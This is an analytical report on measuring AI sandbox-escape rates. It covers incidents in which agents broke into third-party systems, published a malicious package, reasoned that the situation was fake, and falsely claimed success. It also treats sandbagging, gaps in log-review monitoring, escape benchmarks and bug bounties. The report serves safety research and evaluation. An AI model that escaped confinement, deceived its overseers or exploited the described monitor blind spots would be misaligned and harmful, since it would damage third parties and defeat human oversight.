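Calculating an escape rate would require the number of runs and the number of escapes, and outsiders know neither. The available figures measure different things, and none is a count of escapes. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, but it had warned more than 100 organisations about misaligned agent activity by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). An Axios report from the same day, quoted in Parekh's *AI* (2026), said that top AI companies were investigating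 tens of thousands of incidents.

An escape rate calculated from the Hugging Face incident alone wouldn't carry over to other runs, because the agents shared discoveries, many had impossible tasks, and all of them ran without the usual safeguards. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents were attackers, which is somewhere between 0.7% and 7%. One could also reasonably count the whole attack as one escape, since most of the agents involved were following a route that a few had found.

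Published cases are also a selective sample. In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, of which 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from a single OpenAI post. Anthropic may have seven times as many incidents on the list only because it had published more detail, not because its agents misbehave more often.

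The delays in the table are probably shorter than is typical, because the table includes only cases that someone eventually found. The concentration of cases in May and June may also be misleading. OpenAI found many of these cases by searching old runs after the Hugging Face incident, so the pattern depends partly on which runs it has searched and how well.

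## Reviews of past logs and what they had missed

Anthropic began searching its old evaluation logs on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack. By the next day it had found three break-ins, which it disclosed on 30 July. All three happened in tests built by Irregular, the earliest in April. Anthropic's reports on this search and two later ones allow a rare comparison between a clean record and what actually happened.

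### Three searches

The July search covered 141,006 runs of cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs. In four of the runs, Claude attacked the same company, whose name nearly matched the test's fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public registry of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In the last, an internal research model lost contact with its target and broke into an unrelated company's application.

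All of these were open-path crossings. Anthropic had told the models they were offline but had set no limits on where they could look for the flag.

Anthropic had used AI agents to search for the incidents because it wanted to disclose them quickly. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR to examine, it found a set of transcripts from runs with internet access that the agents had missed. That set contained the fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally cut itself off from its target. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software stopped it from doing so, and it went on to break into a third party's machine.

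Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and the logs of helper agents that other agents had started. An automated scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and "no other cases of similar or worse severity."

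The January run got online by the same route that the internal research model used months later. If someone had read the January transcript at the time, Anthropic might have prevented at least the second incident. Operators usually close a route once they know about it, so the routes that stay open longest tend to be the ones whose use nobody notices.

Anthropic couldn't rely on the victims to alert it either, since the first two it contacted had noticed nothing. The Python registry's security systems removed the malicious package within an hour, but Anthropic learned of that run only from its July search.

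### A sound bound on the wrong quantity

If Anthropic had published a record on 22 July of 141,006 runs with no known escape, the rule of three would have given a 95% upper bound of about 2.1 escapes per 100,000 runs. The search then found six affected runs, or about 4.3 per 100,000, which is twice that bound.

The arithmetic was correct, but the bound would have applied to actual escapes only if people noticed every one, and they had noticed none of the six. If Anthropic had assumed that people notice half of all escapes, the bound would have been about 4.2 per 100,000, almost exactly the rate found in the search.

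The incidents also give a rough idea of how good detection was before the search. No one noticed any of the four when they happened. If they were independent, the 95% upper bound on the chance of noticing such an incident is 53%. This rules out near-complete detection, but four cases are too few to show that detection was close to zero.

The figure of 4.3 per 100,000 is a poor estimate of the escape rate. Four of the six runs shared one target, and the same coincidence of names misled the model each time. Those four runs may also have affected one another, since the model found accounts on the company's system that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there. Counting incidents instead of runs gives three in 141,006, or 2.1 per 100,000, the same as the bound. Three may still overstate the number of independent events, because all the incidents happened in tests from the same partner.

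The six runs are probably an undercount of escapes. Anthropic counted cases in which a model got online and then gained unauthorised access to someone's systems. A model that used the open connection only to look around would also have escaped, because the test was supposed to be sealed, but it would not have been counted.

The choice of denominator matters even more.

| What is counted | Count | Denominator | Rate |
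|---|---|---|---|
| Affected runs found in July | 6 | 141,006 runs | 4.3 per 100,000 |
| Separate incidents found in July | 3 | 141,006 runs | 2.1 per 100,000 |
| Affected runs known by September | 7 | 481 million transcripts | 1.5 per 100 million |

The last row has one more affected run than the first, but its rate is about 3,000 times lower. Most of the added transcripts came from work where a break-in of this kind was much less likely. A better denominator would be the number of runs in which the internet connection was open. If that were 1,000 of the 141,006, for example, the July search would have found a break-in in 6 of those 1,000.

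### What the models believed

Whether a model knew it was on the real internet matters for predicting the next escape, though it doesn't change the count of escapes. If the models were simply mistaken, accurate instructions and a closed connection should mostly solve the problem. But if they were willing to ignore signs of real harm, they may do the same in settings where nobody has misled them.

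In July, Anthropic reported that the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, it was also describing the incidents as cases of motivated reasoning and recklessness. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's own statements.

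Mythos 5 changed Anthropic's view the most. During the run, the model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic later showed each result from that run to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in only 1% of cases.

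Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. Just before committing to publish the package, Mythos 5 said the target might be real in about 11% of replays, and in about 88% when the signs of a real internet were stronger. It still went ahead in about 45% of replays, with or without the stronger signs. When told explicitly that the target was live, it did not upload the package by its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

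In July, the internal research model's behaviour had seemed reassuring because it recognised a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so its restraint in the original run was probably luck. A transcript shows only one of many ways a run could have gone, so a good outcome is weak evidence of how the model would usually behave.

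When Anthropic interrupted the run to question Claude Opus 4.7, the model answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. When Anthropic asked who had given that permission, the model always conceded that it had none.

This evidence also has weaknesses. The models' answers depended on how Anthropic phrased the questions, the replays simulated the outside world's responses, and tools for reading the models' internal activity gave only weak support. But replays can test whether a stated belief was driving the behavior, which reading a log can't do. For Mythos 5, changing what it said about the danger mostly didn't change what it did. Anthropic has since rebuilt the situations as simulated tests for newer models.

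### How much a search that finds nothing can prove

Anthropic's July search missed the January incident because the incident's transcript was not among the 141,006 that the agents read. So the first thing to ask about a search that finds nothing is how the searchers chose what to search.

Before July, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works well for common problems but often misses rare ones. A random 10% sample has about a 52% chance of including at least one of seven affected runs, and a 1% sample has about a 7% chance. Real-time monitoring can have gaps too. According to the news site CTech, Anthropic said it had such monitoring but hadn't configured it for this threat because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

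The scan of 481 million transcripts selected those that showed signs of internet access, so it would be weaker evidence about agents that reached other internal systems without going online. A separate review, which Anthropic reported on 31 August, looked for breakouts and misconfigurations in recent internal evaluations. It found no breakouts in the evaluations that used Anthropic's own sandbox tools. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. This is reassuring about the barriers in those runs, but all four known incidents happened in a partner's environment.

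A reviewer who reads a transcript may also fail to recognise an escape in it. A search's overall sensitivity is the chance that it finds a given escape. For a two-stage search, this is the product of three shares: the share of escapes whose transcripts the search covers, the share of those that the first stage flags, and the share of flagged escapes that the reviewer recognises. If these are 95%, 90% and 90%, the search finds about 77% of escapes.

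A developer can use the search's sensitivity to work out how much they can conclude from a search that finds nothing. If one escape is hidden in the logs, a search with 77% sensitivity will miss it 23% of the time. If five are hidden and the search finds or misses each independently, it will miss all five less than 0.1% of the time. So finding nothing is strong evidence against many hidden escapes, unless they share a feature that makes the search miss them, and weaker evidence against a single one.

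Anthropic's largest scan found all four known incidents again, which is useful evidence of its sensitivity. If those incidents had been a random sample of all similar ones, four out of four would put a 95% lower bound of 47% on the scan's sensitivity. At 47%, the scan would have missed any one further incident more than half the time, and all of five further incidents about 4% of the time. But the four were not a random sample, because Anthropic had already found them by other means and knew what they looked like when it designed the scan. The scan may therefore be worse at finding anything unfamiliar.

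Developers can measure sensitivity better by planting staged escapes, as long as they test the whole system. Before Claude Mythos Preview was released, Anthropic's red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, tested the company's system for monitoring the model. A correction to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) clarified that they had tested only one key component of that system. A good result for one component doesn't show how sensitive the others are, and a system whose parts work in sequence can't catch more than its least sensitive part does.

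A detector can also be unhelpful because it flags too many legitimate tests, even if it catches every known incident. Anthropic ran the filters that normally block hacking requests to its models on three of the incident transcripts, and they would have blocked all three. But they triggered near the start, probably because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. Even when Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the filters flagged many turns from before the models got online. They would therefore also stop many legitimate tests, so Anthropic doesn't use them in these evaluations. To find escapes among hacking tests, a developer needs a detector that responds differently when the agent leaves the test environment.

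An agent's stated reasoning can also mislead human and automated reviewers. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident for this reason.

People sometimes wrongly dismiss what a detector finds. In its checks of training environments, Anthropic found that human reviewers had rejected some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use too long. People also can't read all 9.2 million flagged transcripts, which at five minutes each would take one person more than 380 years of full-time work. Even five minutes is short for reviewing runs like those in the four incidents, which lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Developers will have to rely on AI reviewers for most of this reading, and a reviewer from the same family as the agent may share its blind spots.

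Whether a review finds nothing also depends on how serious a case must be to count. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder behavior during tests and everyday internal work. Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged all this much less severe than the four incidents, so its September statement remains true. But at least getting around the tool's limits could count as an escape, if they were meant to keep those pages out of reach. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access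 for its internal evaluations.

METR's planned investigation could address some of these doubts. Anthropic agreed to give METR eight weeks, with the option of more, and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. An outside reviewer has less to gain from setting the threshold too high. The arrangement was already useful, because Anthropic found the missed transcripts while preparing for the investigation.

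### Counts from other reviews and monitors

Other published counts are harder to interpret because they rarely have a clear unit or denominator. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI documented 19 individual actions by Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in its own tests. A single run could include several of these actions. The total is not a count of escapes, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. It is also unrelated to the 19 cases on OpenAI's disclosure page.

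Counting requests or images can make a small number of runs look much larger. Parekh relays a report, based on data from the AI research firm Transluce, that OpenAI's agents hit a United Nations trade data site more than 16,000 times between April and June. A single agent can make thousands of requests, so these might have come from a handful of runs or from thousands. Parekh also relays OpenAI's disclosure of dozens of incidents in which its agents sent data from internal training and testing systems to outside websites, including 53 images from ChatGPT users. The number of incidents is a better guide than the number of images to how often something went wrong, but calculating a rate would also require the total number of runs.

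The largest figure by far, the tens of thousands of incidents under investigation in September, comes from *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report that relied on unnamed sources. The figure covers cases in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Escaping a sandbox is only one such step, and others include creating message boards and trying to bypass monitors. The total includes both successful and failed attempts, and it combines real-world behavior with behavior in tests where the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the incidents so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

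A count like this is good evidence that a short list of public cases leaves out many others, though it is a poor measure of how often agents escape. The count also shows that many failed escape attempts could be studied if the companies separate them from the rest.

The count can't be turned into a rate without better information about how many runs or transcripts it came from. Mills reports that the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Twenty thousand incidents would be a rate of 10% in 200,000 runs, but about 0.004% in 481 million transcripts, the size of Anthropic's scan.

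Some monitoring figures are rates. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions and transferring data without authorisation in less than 0.0002%. A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds or thousands of them in one run. If the model had a 0.01% chance of getting around a restriction in each completion, independently of the others, a run of 1,000 completions would have almost a 10% chance of including at least one case. The results would be much easier to compare with a record of runs without an escape if the rate were also reported per run. Either rate would include only the cases that the monitoring caught.

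## Tests of ability: attacking sandboxes on purpose

Experimenters get far more attempts per run when they tell a model to escape. The million ordinary runs in the earlier example contained 100 attempts, and an ability test can produce that many in 100 runs. Experimenters can also detect nearly every escape if the model has to hand in a secret that it can find only outside the sandbox. But when an attempt fails, they can't tell whether the barrier is sound or the agent is unskilled, unless they know that a way out exists.

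### Planted weaknesses

SandboxEscapeBench, which AISI built with the University of Oxford, deliberately includes a way out. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes its design as a sandbox within a sandbox. A container with a planted weakness runs inside a virtual machine with no known weaknesses, so an agent that escapes the container is still confined. The flag is in a file on the virtual machine that the agent can read only after leaving the container.

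Of the 18 scenarios, four have a weakness in the software that coordinates groups of containers, eight in the software that runs each container, and six in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which containers share with the machine they run on. The agent knows that it is in a container and that its goal is to get out, but not which weakness the scenario contains. It can run commands but has no web search tool, and nobody tries to stop it. To check that each scenario could be solved, the researchers gave a model the solution.

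They first tested nine models, with five runs per scenario and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per run. A security expert rated each scenario's difficulty from 1 to 5, and two others largely agreed. The table gives the results for the two strongest models.

| Difficulty | Scenarios | Kind of weakness | Time an expert would need | Success of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
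|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6 | Careless settings | Up to 30 minutes | Nearly always |
| 3 | 7 | Excessive permissions or documented flaws | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 40% |
| 4–5 | 5 | Complex documented flaws | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 0% |

Smaller models did much worse. Over all scenarios, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 49% of runs, compared with 18% for Haiku 4.5, from the same model family, and 16% for GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights anyone can download. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. Many runs cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could afford a lot of them.

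The zeros in the last row are weaker evidence than they look. A model that fails all five tries at a scenario could still have a 45% chance of success per try, by the exact bound. Pooling the five hardest scenarios gives 25 tries and lowers the bound to 11%, assuming the scenarios are equally hard. Marchand and colleagues warn against treating a lack of successes at one token budget as proof that a sandbox has no weakness, and every sandbox in their scenarios had one.

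The zeros also didn't last. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5, solved every scenario at least once in five runs. Part of the improvement may come from a higher token limit, which the researchers raised to 100 million per run for the later models. Either way, a developer who left a difficult flaw unrepaired because of the March results would soon have been vulnerable. The public scenarios are now too easy to measure further progress, though AISI keeps a private set for its own tests.

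In many of their failed runs, the later models crashed their own sandboxes. This happened in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs, 20 of 31 for Claude Opus 4.6, 19 of 30 for GPT-5.4 Pro and 15 of 32 for GPT-5.5. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would end the run and attract attention. That makes sense for predicting completed escapes, but a crash can also be a near miss, like the eroded seals on the shuttle, because the same attack might work after some adjustment. Developers should report crashes separately from runs in which the agent made no progress.

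### What planted weaknesses leave open

A test of this kind measures how likely an agent is to exploit a hole of a known type if one exists, not how likely a particular sandbox is to have one. If an agent gets through 80% of planted weaknesses, its chance of getting out of a real sandbox could be anywhere from zero to more than 80%, depending on what holes that sandbox has.

The test does provide a little evidence about unplanned holes, because specialists designing a sandbox with exactly one way out left others open. While developing the scenarios, the researchers found and closed four unintended routes that models had used to reach the flag. Two relied on default settings in the outer machine, and two used a different documented flaw from the planted one. However, according to AISI, every successful breakout in the early results used a weakness that someone had already disclosed, so they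 don't show that those models could discover a new one.

Marchand and colleagues also tried telling the models what the weakness was. This roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard scenarios but helped GPT-5 little once it had a reasonable token budget. Much of Opus 4.5's difficulty was therefore in finding the weakness. A barrier that has held because agents hadn't found its weakness could become much less safe once someone publishes that weakness or agents can share discoveries, as they did in the Hugging Face incident.

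Software testers have planted faults for a similar purpose since the 1970s, in a method called error seeding. They add known errors to a program, have another team test it, and use the share of planted errors that the team finds to estimate how many real ones remain. If the team finds 15 of 20 planted errors and 6 real ones, it has presumably found about three quarters of the real ones too. The program would then have had about 8 real errors, of which 2 are left. In general, the estimated number of real errors is

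*n* × *S*/*s*,

where *n* is the number of real errors found, *S* the number planted and *s* the number of planted errors found.

The estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If they are harder to find, more errors remain than the team estimates. A developer relies on the same assumption when it uses planted weaknesses as the positive control for an attack on a real sandbox. An agent that finds 90% of planted weaknesses would miss a single real hole of the same difficulty only 10% of the time. But a flaw that nobody has discovered is probably harder to find than a documented one, which the model may have read about in training.

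Comparing two independent searches can show roughly how many flaws a program has, just as ecologists estimate fish populations by comparing two catches. If two teams each find ten flaws and five are the same, each team has found half of the other's flaws. This suggests that each has found about half of all the flaws, so the total is about twenty. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) explains why this doesn't work for fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see if any make it fail. It is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw, and the two searches aren't independent. Two searches by copies of the same AI model wouldn't be independent either. They would tend to find the same flaws, and the large overlap would wrongly suggest that few others remained.

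### Rewards for a real escape

Some companies pay people to break out of sandboxes with no planted weaknesses. These programmes test whether skilled attackers can find a way through a real barrier. Three of them have published rules and results for virtual machines.

| Programme | Period | Relevant reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's kvmCTF | From June 2024 | $250,000 for a full escape | Full reward paid for a flaw disclosed in July 2026 |
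| Pwn2Own Berlin | May 2026 | $200,000 for an escape from VMware ESXi that reached another customer's machine | One success, one failure to finish in time |
| Vercel Sandbox | 18 August to 1 September 2026 | $50,000 per report, from a pool of $1 million | One critical finding |

Google (2024) offered its reward for escapes through previously unknown flaws in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. It also set smaller rewards for partial results, from $10,000 for a limited ability to read the host's memory to $100,000 for the ability to change any chosen part of it. Partial results are useful because they show how far an attack got without escaping.

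The flaw that earned the full reward had gone unnoticed for 16 years, according to *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes*. When it became public, University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) reported no known attacks using it. Affected systems could therefore have gone years without a recorded escape.

Pwn2Own is a contest in which researchers demonstrate attacks on stage within a time limit. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that the contest awarded $1,298,250 for 47 previously unknown flaws. One researcher escaped from VMware ESXi, a product that runs many virtual machines on one server, and VMware (2026) confirmed that this was the only successful attempt on its products. Another researcher couldn't get an attack on ESXi working in the time allowed. That failure is weak evidence that the barrier is strong, since the same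 attack might have worked with more time.

The number of slots also limited the contest's totals. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026) reports that the contest ran out of slots for the first time in its 19-year history and closed registration early. Some researchers may therefore have had working attacks they never got to demonstrate.

Coding agents were a new category that year. Rashidi notes that entrants had to cross a security boundary while the agent was doing an ordinary task, and that persuading a model to produce forbidden text didn't count. Researchers found flaws in all three products, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. These results show that outsiders can attack users through an agent's software, but not that the agents would escape on their own.

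Vercel, a company that hosts websites and software, sells sandboxes for running code from AI agents and other untrusted sources. Each sandbox is a virtual machine built with Firecracker, whose designers kept it small to leave less to attack. Vercel (2026) invited researchers to get past either the virtual machine or the limits on its network connections, and paid only for live demonstrations. Before the programme began, Vercel's chief technology officer had used an AI model without safeguards to attack the sandbox, and the model had not escaped.

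The outside researchers got further. In *PwnEscape*, Yibelo (2026) describes how a human-led team found a promising flaw in Linux within three days, with GPT-5.6 Sol doing much of the analysis. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that the flaw let the team read the host's memory from Vercel's live sandboxes, but that they took control of a host only in laboratory tests. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) gives the reported payout as $50,000. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that another team published a separate flaw in the sandbox's network filter about six weeks after the programme closed.

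AI models can also make open-ended attacks with little human help. In August 2026, an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits told GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to get out of an ordinary virtual machine. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) counts three escapes. In the first, the model attacked through the 16-year-old flaw, made public a few weeks earlier, but froze the host before finishing. After the engineer installed the available updates, the model got out using flaws whose fixes had not reached that version of Linux. The engineer then rebuilt the virtual machine software from the latest source code, and the model got out again, this time using several flaws that nobody had reported.

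The model failed against Firecracker, though it crashed the host. Trail of Bits concludes that Firecracker is a much harder target but that the model might have succeeded with more time. One engineer ran the trial on one computer and didn't repeat the runs, so it doesn't give a success rate. Still, three successes against one virtual machine and none against the other are better evidence that the two differ than two clean records from ordinary use would be.

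### What an unclaimed reward shows

An unclaimed reward for escaping a sandbox is better evidence about what an attack costs than about whether the sandbox is secure. Researchers who work for the money will look for a flaw only if they expect the search to cost less than the reward multiplied by their chance of winning it. A one-in-five chance at $250,000, for example, justifies spending up to $50,000. If nobody claims that reward, the people able to win it may just have expected the search to cost more.

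Inferring from an unclaimed reward that no flaw exists also requires that capable people knew about the reward, had time to compete and had no better offer. Vercel's pool of $1 million was large, but it paid at most $50,000 per report, a fifth of what Google offered for a full escape through KVM. A researcher who knew of such a flaw might well have gone to Google instead. If Vercel's reward had gone unclaimed, that would have been weak evidence that no such flaw existed.

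The cost of finding flaws has since fallen. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes a single run in which the company's AI system found and validated 948 flaws in Linux and wrote patches for them. Each flaw lets someone with limited rights on a machine take full control of it. The run cost $1.2 million, and *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) gives the cost as roughly $1,280 per flaw.

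This price is more relevant to containers, which share the host's kernel. It is not the price of escaping a virtual machine, because taking control of the system inside one doesn't give control of the host. The next flaw may also cost more than the average, since a search may find the easy ones first. But a search that once took a specialist weeks may now be cheap enough for people who would never have entered a contest. An unclaimed reward from 2024 shows only that an escape looked too expensive to people using that year's tools.

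But when vulnerabilities are easier to find, a new programme can provide stronger evidence. If many attackers with strong models search for an escape and find none, that is better evidence that the sandbox is secure than a few specialists finding none. Defenders can run the same searches and fix what they find before an agent uses it. They would need to repeat the searches when better models appear, because OpenAI found that stronger models find more vulnerabilities.

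### Residual risk after a search finds nothing

A search that has found no flaws may have covered nearly everything it could reach, or it may have stopped too early. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme developed a way to tell which, by treating a fuzzer like a biologist collecting species, where each species is a distinct path that an input takes through the program. If the fuzzer keeps finding new paths, the search has further to go, even if none of those paths has revealed a flaw.

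The important quantity is the discovery probability, the chance that the next input takes a path not seen before. After 100 hours of one fuzzing campaign, it was about 2 in 100 million, so the tester could expect to try about 50 million more inputs before seeing a new path.

The standard estimate of the chance that the next input takes a new path is the number of paths seen exactly once divided by the number of inputs. If 20 paths each appeared only once in a million inputs, the chance is about 20 in a million. The reasoning is that if many paths have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up yet. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains that the estimate comes from Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, whose work breaking German naval codes required them to estimate the probability of events they had never seen.

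*Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) defines residual risk as the chance that the next input reveals a bug, and uses the discovery probability as an upper limit on it. This limit holds if any input that reveals a new bug also does something the tester would count as new. If all the inputs are independent, the rule of three gives a smaller upper limit in the example above, 3 in a million. The discovery probability also helps show whether the search was still reaching new parts of the program when it stopped.

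Böhme's *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that such an estimate covers only flaws that this fuzzer, or an attacker's equally powerful one, could reach. For example, if an Android app fails only when the battery is low, and the fuzzer can't simulate a low battery, then fuzzing will never reveal the flaw and the estimate won't include it. The tester must also be able to recognise a flaw when an input triggers it. The simple formula also assumes that each input is an independent draw from the same distribution, but many modern fuzzers choose new inputs based on the results of earlier ones.

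*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* is more pessimistic, concluding that fuzzing provides little or no empirical evidence about which vulnerabilities remain. This is compatible with Böhme's position, because his method estimates how likely the same search is to find something if it continues, not how many flaws the program contains.

A developer could apply the idea to escape attempts by classifying each one by the approach the agent tried. If 6 approaches each appeared exactly once in 200 failed attempts, the chance that the next attempt will use a new approach is about 3%. A figure that high would be a good reason to keep testing. A much lower one would suggest this agent had run out of new approaches, but a stronger agent might have others.

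The assumption of independence is especially doubtful for such attempts. Yibelo's team used software that kept hypotheses and failed experiments on record from one session to the next, and the Trail of Bits model worked for about 12 hours at a stretch, backtracking when an approach failed. Starting every attempt afresh would make the estimate more trustworthy, but the test would leave out the persistence that makes these attackers dangerous.

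### Models that perform below their ability

An ability test under-elicits a model if it fails to bring out what the model can do. In SandboxEscapeBench, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of runs and the older GPT-5 in 50%. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened GPT-5.2's skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 also refused 4 of the 18 tasks in its first response, used refusal-like language in about 46% of runs, and stopped before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed runs. Its score probably reflects a lack of persistence as well as a lack of skill.

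Opus 4.5, by contrast, kept working until it reached the token limit in every failed run, so its scores of zero on the hardest scenarios are better evidence that it lacked the ability, at least with that budget. The researchers also used a fairly simple agent, and note that web search, a lasting memory or better planning software might have improved the results. Developers who want an upper limit on a model's ability should test it with at least the tools and budget it will have in use, and without the refusals that an attacker might remove.

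A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, if it recognised the test and preferred to seem harmless, for example to avoid tighter restrictions. Running more trials makes it less likely that a capable model fails them all by bad luck, but doesn't help if the model holds back every time. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can escape, and a 10% chance that, if it can, it would deliberately fail every attempt. The probability that the model can escape then never falls below about 9%, however many failures the developer observes.

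Developers can look for signs that a model is hiding its ability. A model that fails even when it has the full solution probably isn't failing for lack of knowledge, so the tests that Marchand and colleagues used to check their scenarios could also help show whether a model is trying. A new model that does worse than its predecessor also deserves a closer look. Developers can also reward a model in training for success at similar tasks. This should make it harder for the model to keep hiding its ability, but it may also make the model better at escaping.

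None of these checks is as reliable for failures as the flag is for successes. DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed success in 87% of the failed runs that the researchers examined for such claims, and the grader rejected its answers because they didn't match the flag. The test rules out faked successes, but a model can still easily fail on purpose. Outside attackers provide a partial check because they get paid only if they succeed, which gives them good reason to try other prompts and tools when a model gives up.

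## Tests of willingness: whether models cross boundaries unasked

Most agents in a sandbox aren't told to escape, so an ability test is little help in predicting how often they will try. In a willingness test, experimenters don't tell the model to escape, but they give it a reason and an opportunity to go beyond its limits. The share of runs in which it tries is an estimate of the attempt rate.

Many of the willingness tests published in 2026 took place in simulations. A second model, the auditor, simulates the outside world and makes up the result of each command, so the tested model can't harm anyone. The auditor also determines whether the tested model gets past a barrier, so these tests can measure attempts but not the strength of a real sandbox.

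### Why an agent might try

An agent can try to leave a sandbox to finish its task, without wanting freedom. In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its logs, the models kept working on their exercises throughout. If an agent has learned in training to keep going and runs out of permitted ways to finish a task, it may treat the boundary as one more obstacle.

One set of replays supports this explanation. Anthropic restarted the run in which its internal research model had lost contact with its target, adding instructions that let the model end the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. The model gave up within four turns in every replay that began when it discovered that the target was down. It gave up within ten turns in only 40% of the replays that began later, when it was debating whether the internet it could reach was real.

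Hacking tests are especially likely to produce attempts to cross boundaries. Anthropic writes that these tests select for persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that agents often look for another way when a target is offline or a task can't be completed. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to check that every challenge has a solution before running it.

### Anthropic's replications

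*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes three simulated scenarios that Anthropic built after the incidents. The first is a capture-the-flag exercise that a model can solve only by going outside the stated scope, onto an imitation of the internet. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system. The second consists of coding jobs that are unrelated to security but that a model can't finish without probing or breaking the boundary of a simulated sandbox. Anthropic counted concrete attempts to cross that boundary.

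| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The hacking figures come from 150 runs. Mythos 5 did much worse than any other model there, while its successors Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm in roughly 30% of runs. The ranking changes in the second column, so a developer who had run only one of these tests could not have predicted the other result well. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but in Anthropic's own figures Sonnet 4.6 tried more often. Mythos 5.1 made no attempts in the coding jobs, although it was no better than Opus 5 in the hacking exercise.

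The third scenario is a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, with easy exploits so that skill matters less. None of the eight models in the table attacked the imitation Hugging Face, but a variant of Opus 4.8 attacked it in 38% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately trained this variant on tasks where a model can earn the reward by cheating, so the result is good evidence that training can greatly change the attempt rate.

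Anthropic advises caution about the absolute rates. The auditor tries to bring out bad behavior, which probably makes the rates higher than they would be in a fixed environment. Anthropic also doesn't know how often the conditions in the scenarios, such as an impossible task or unclear permission, come up in real use.

Another difficulty is that in the hacking exercise the models did serious harm only after reasoning that the situation was in some way fake. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only when they said, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

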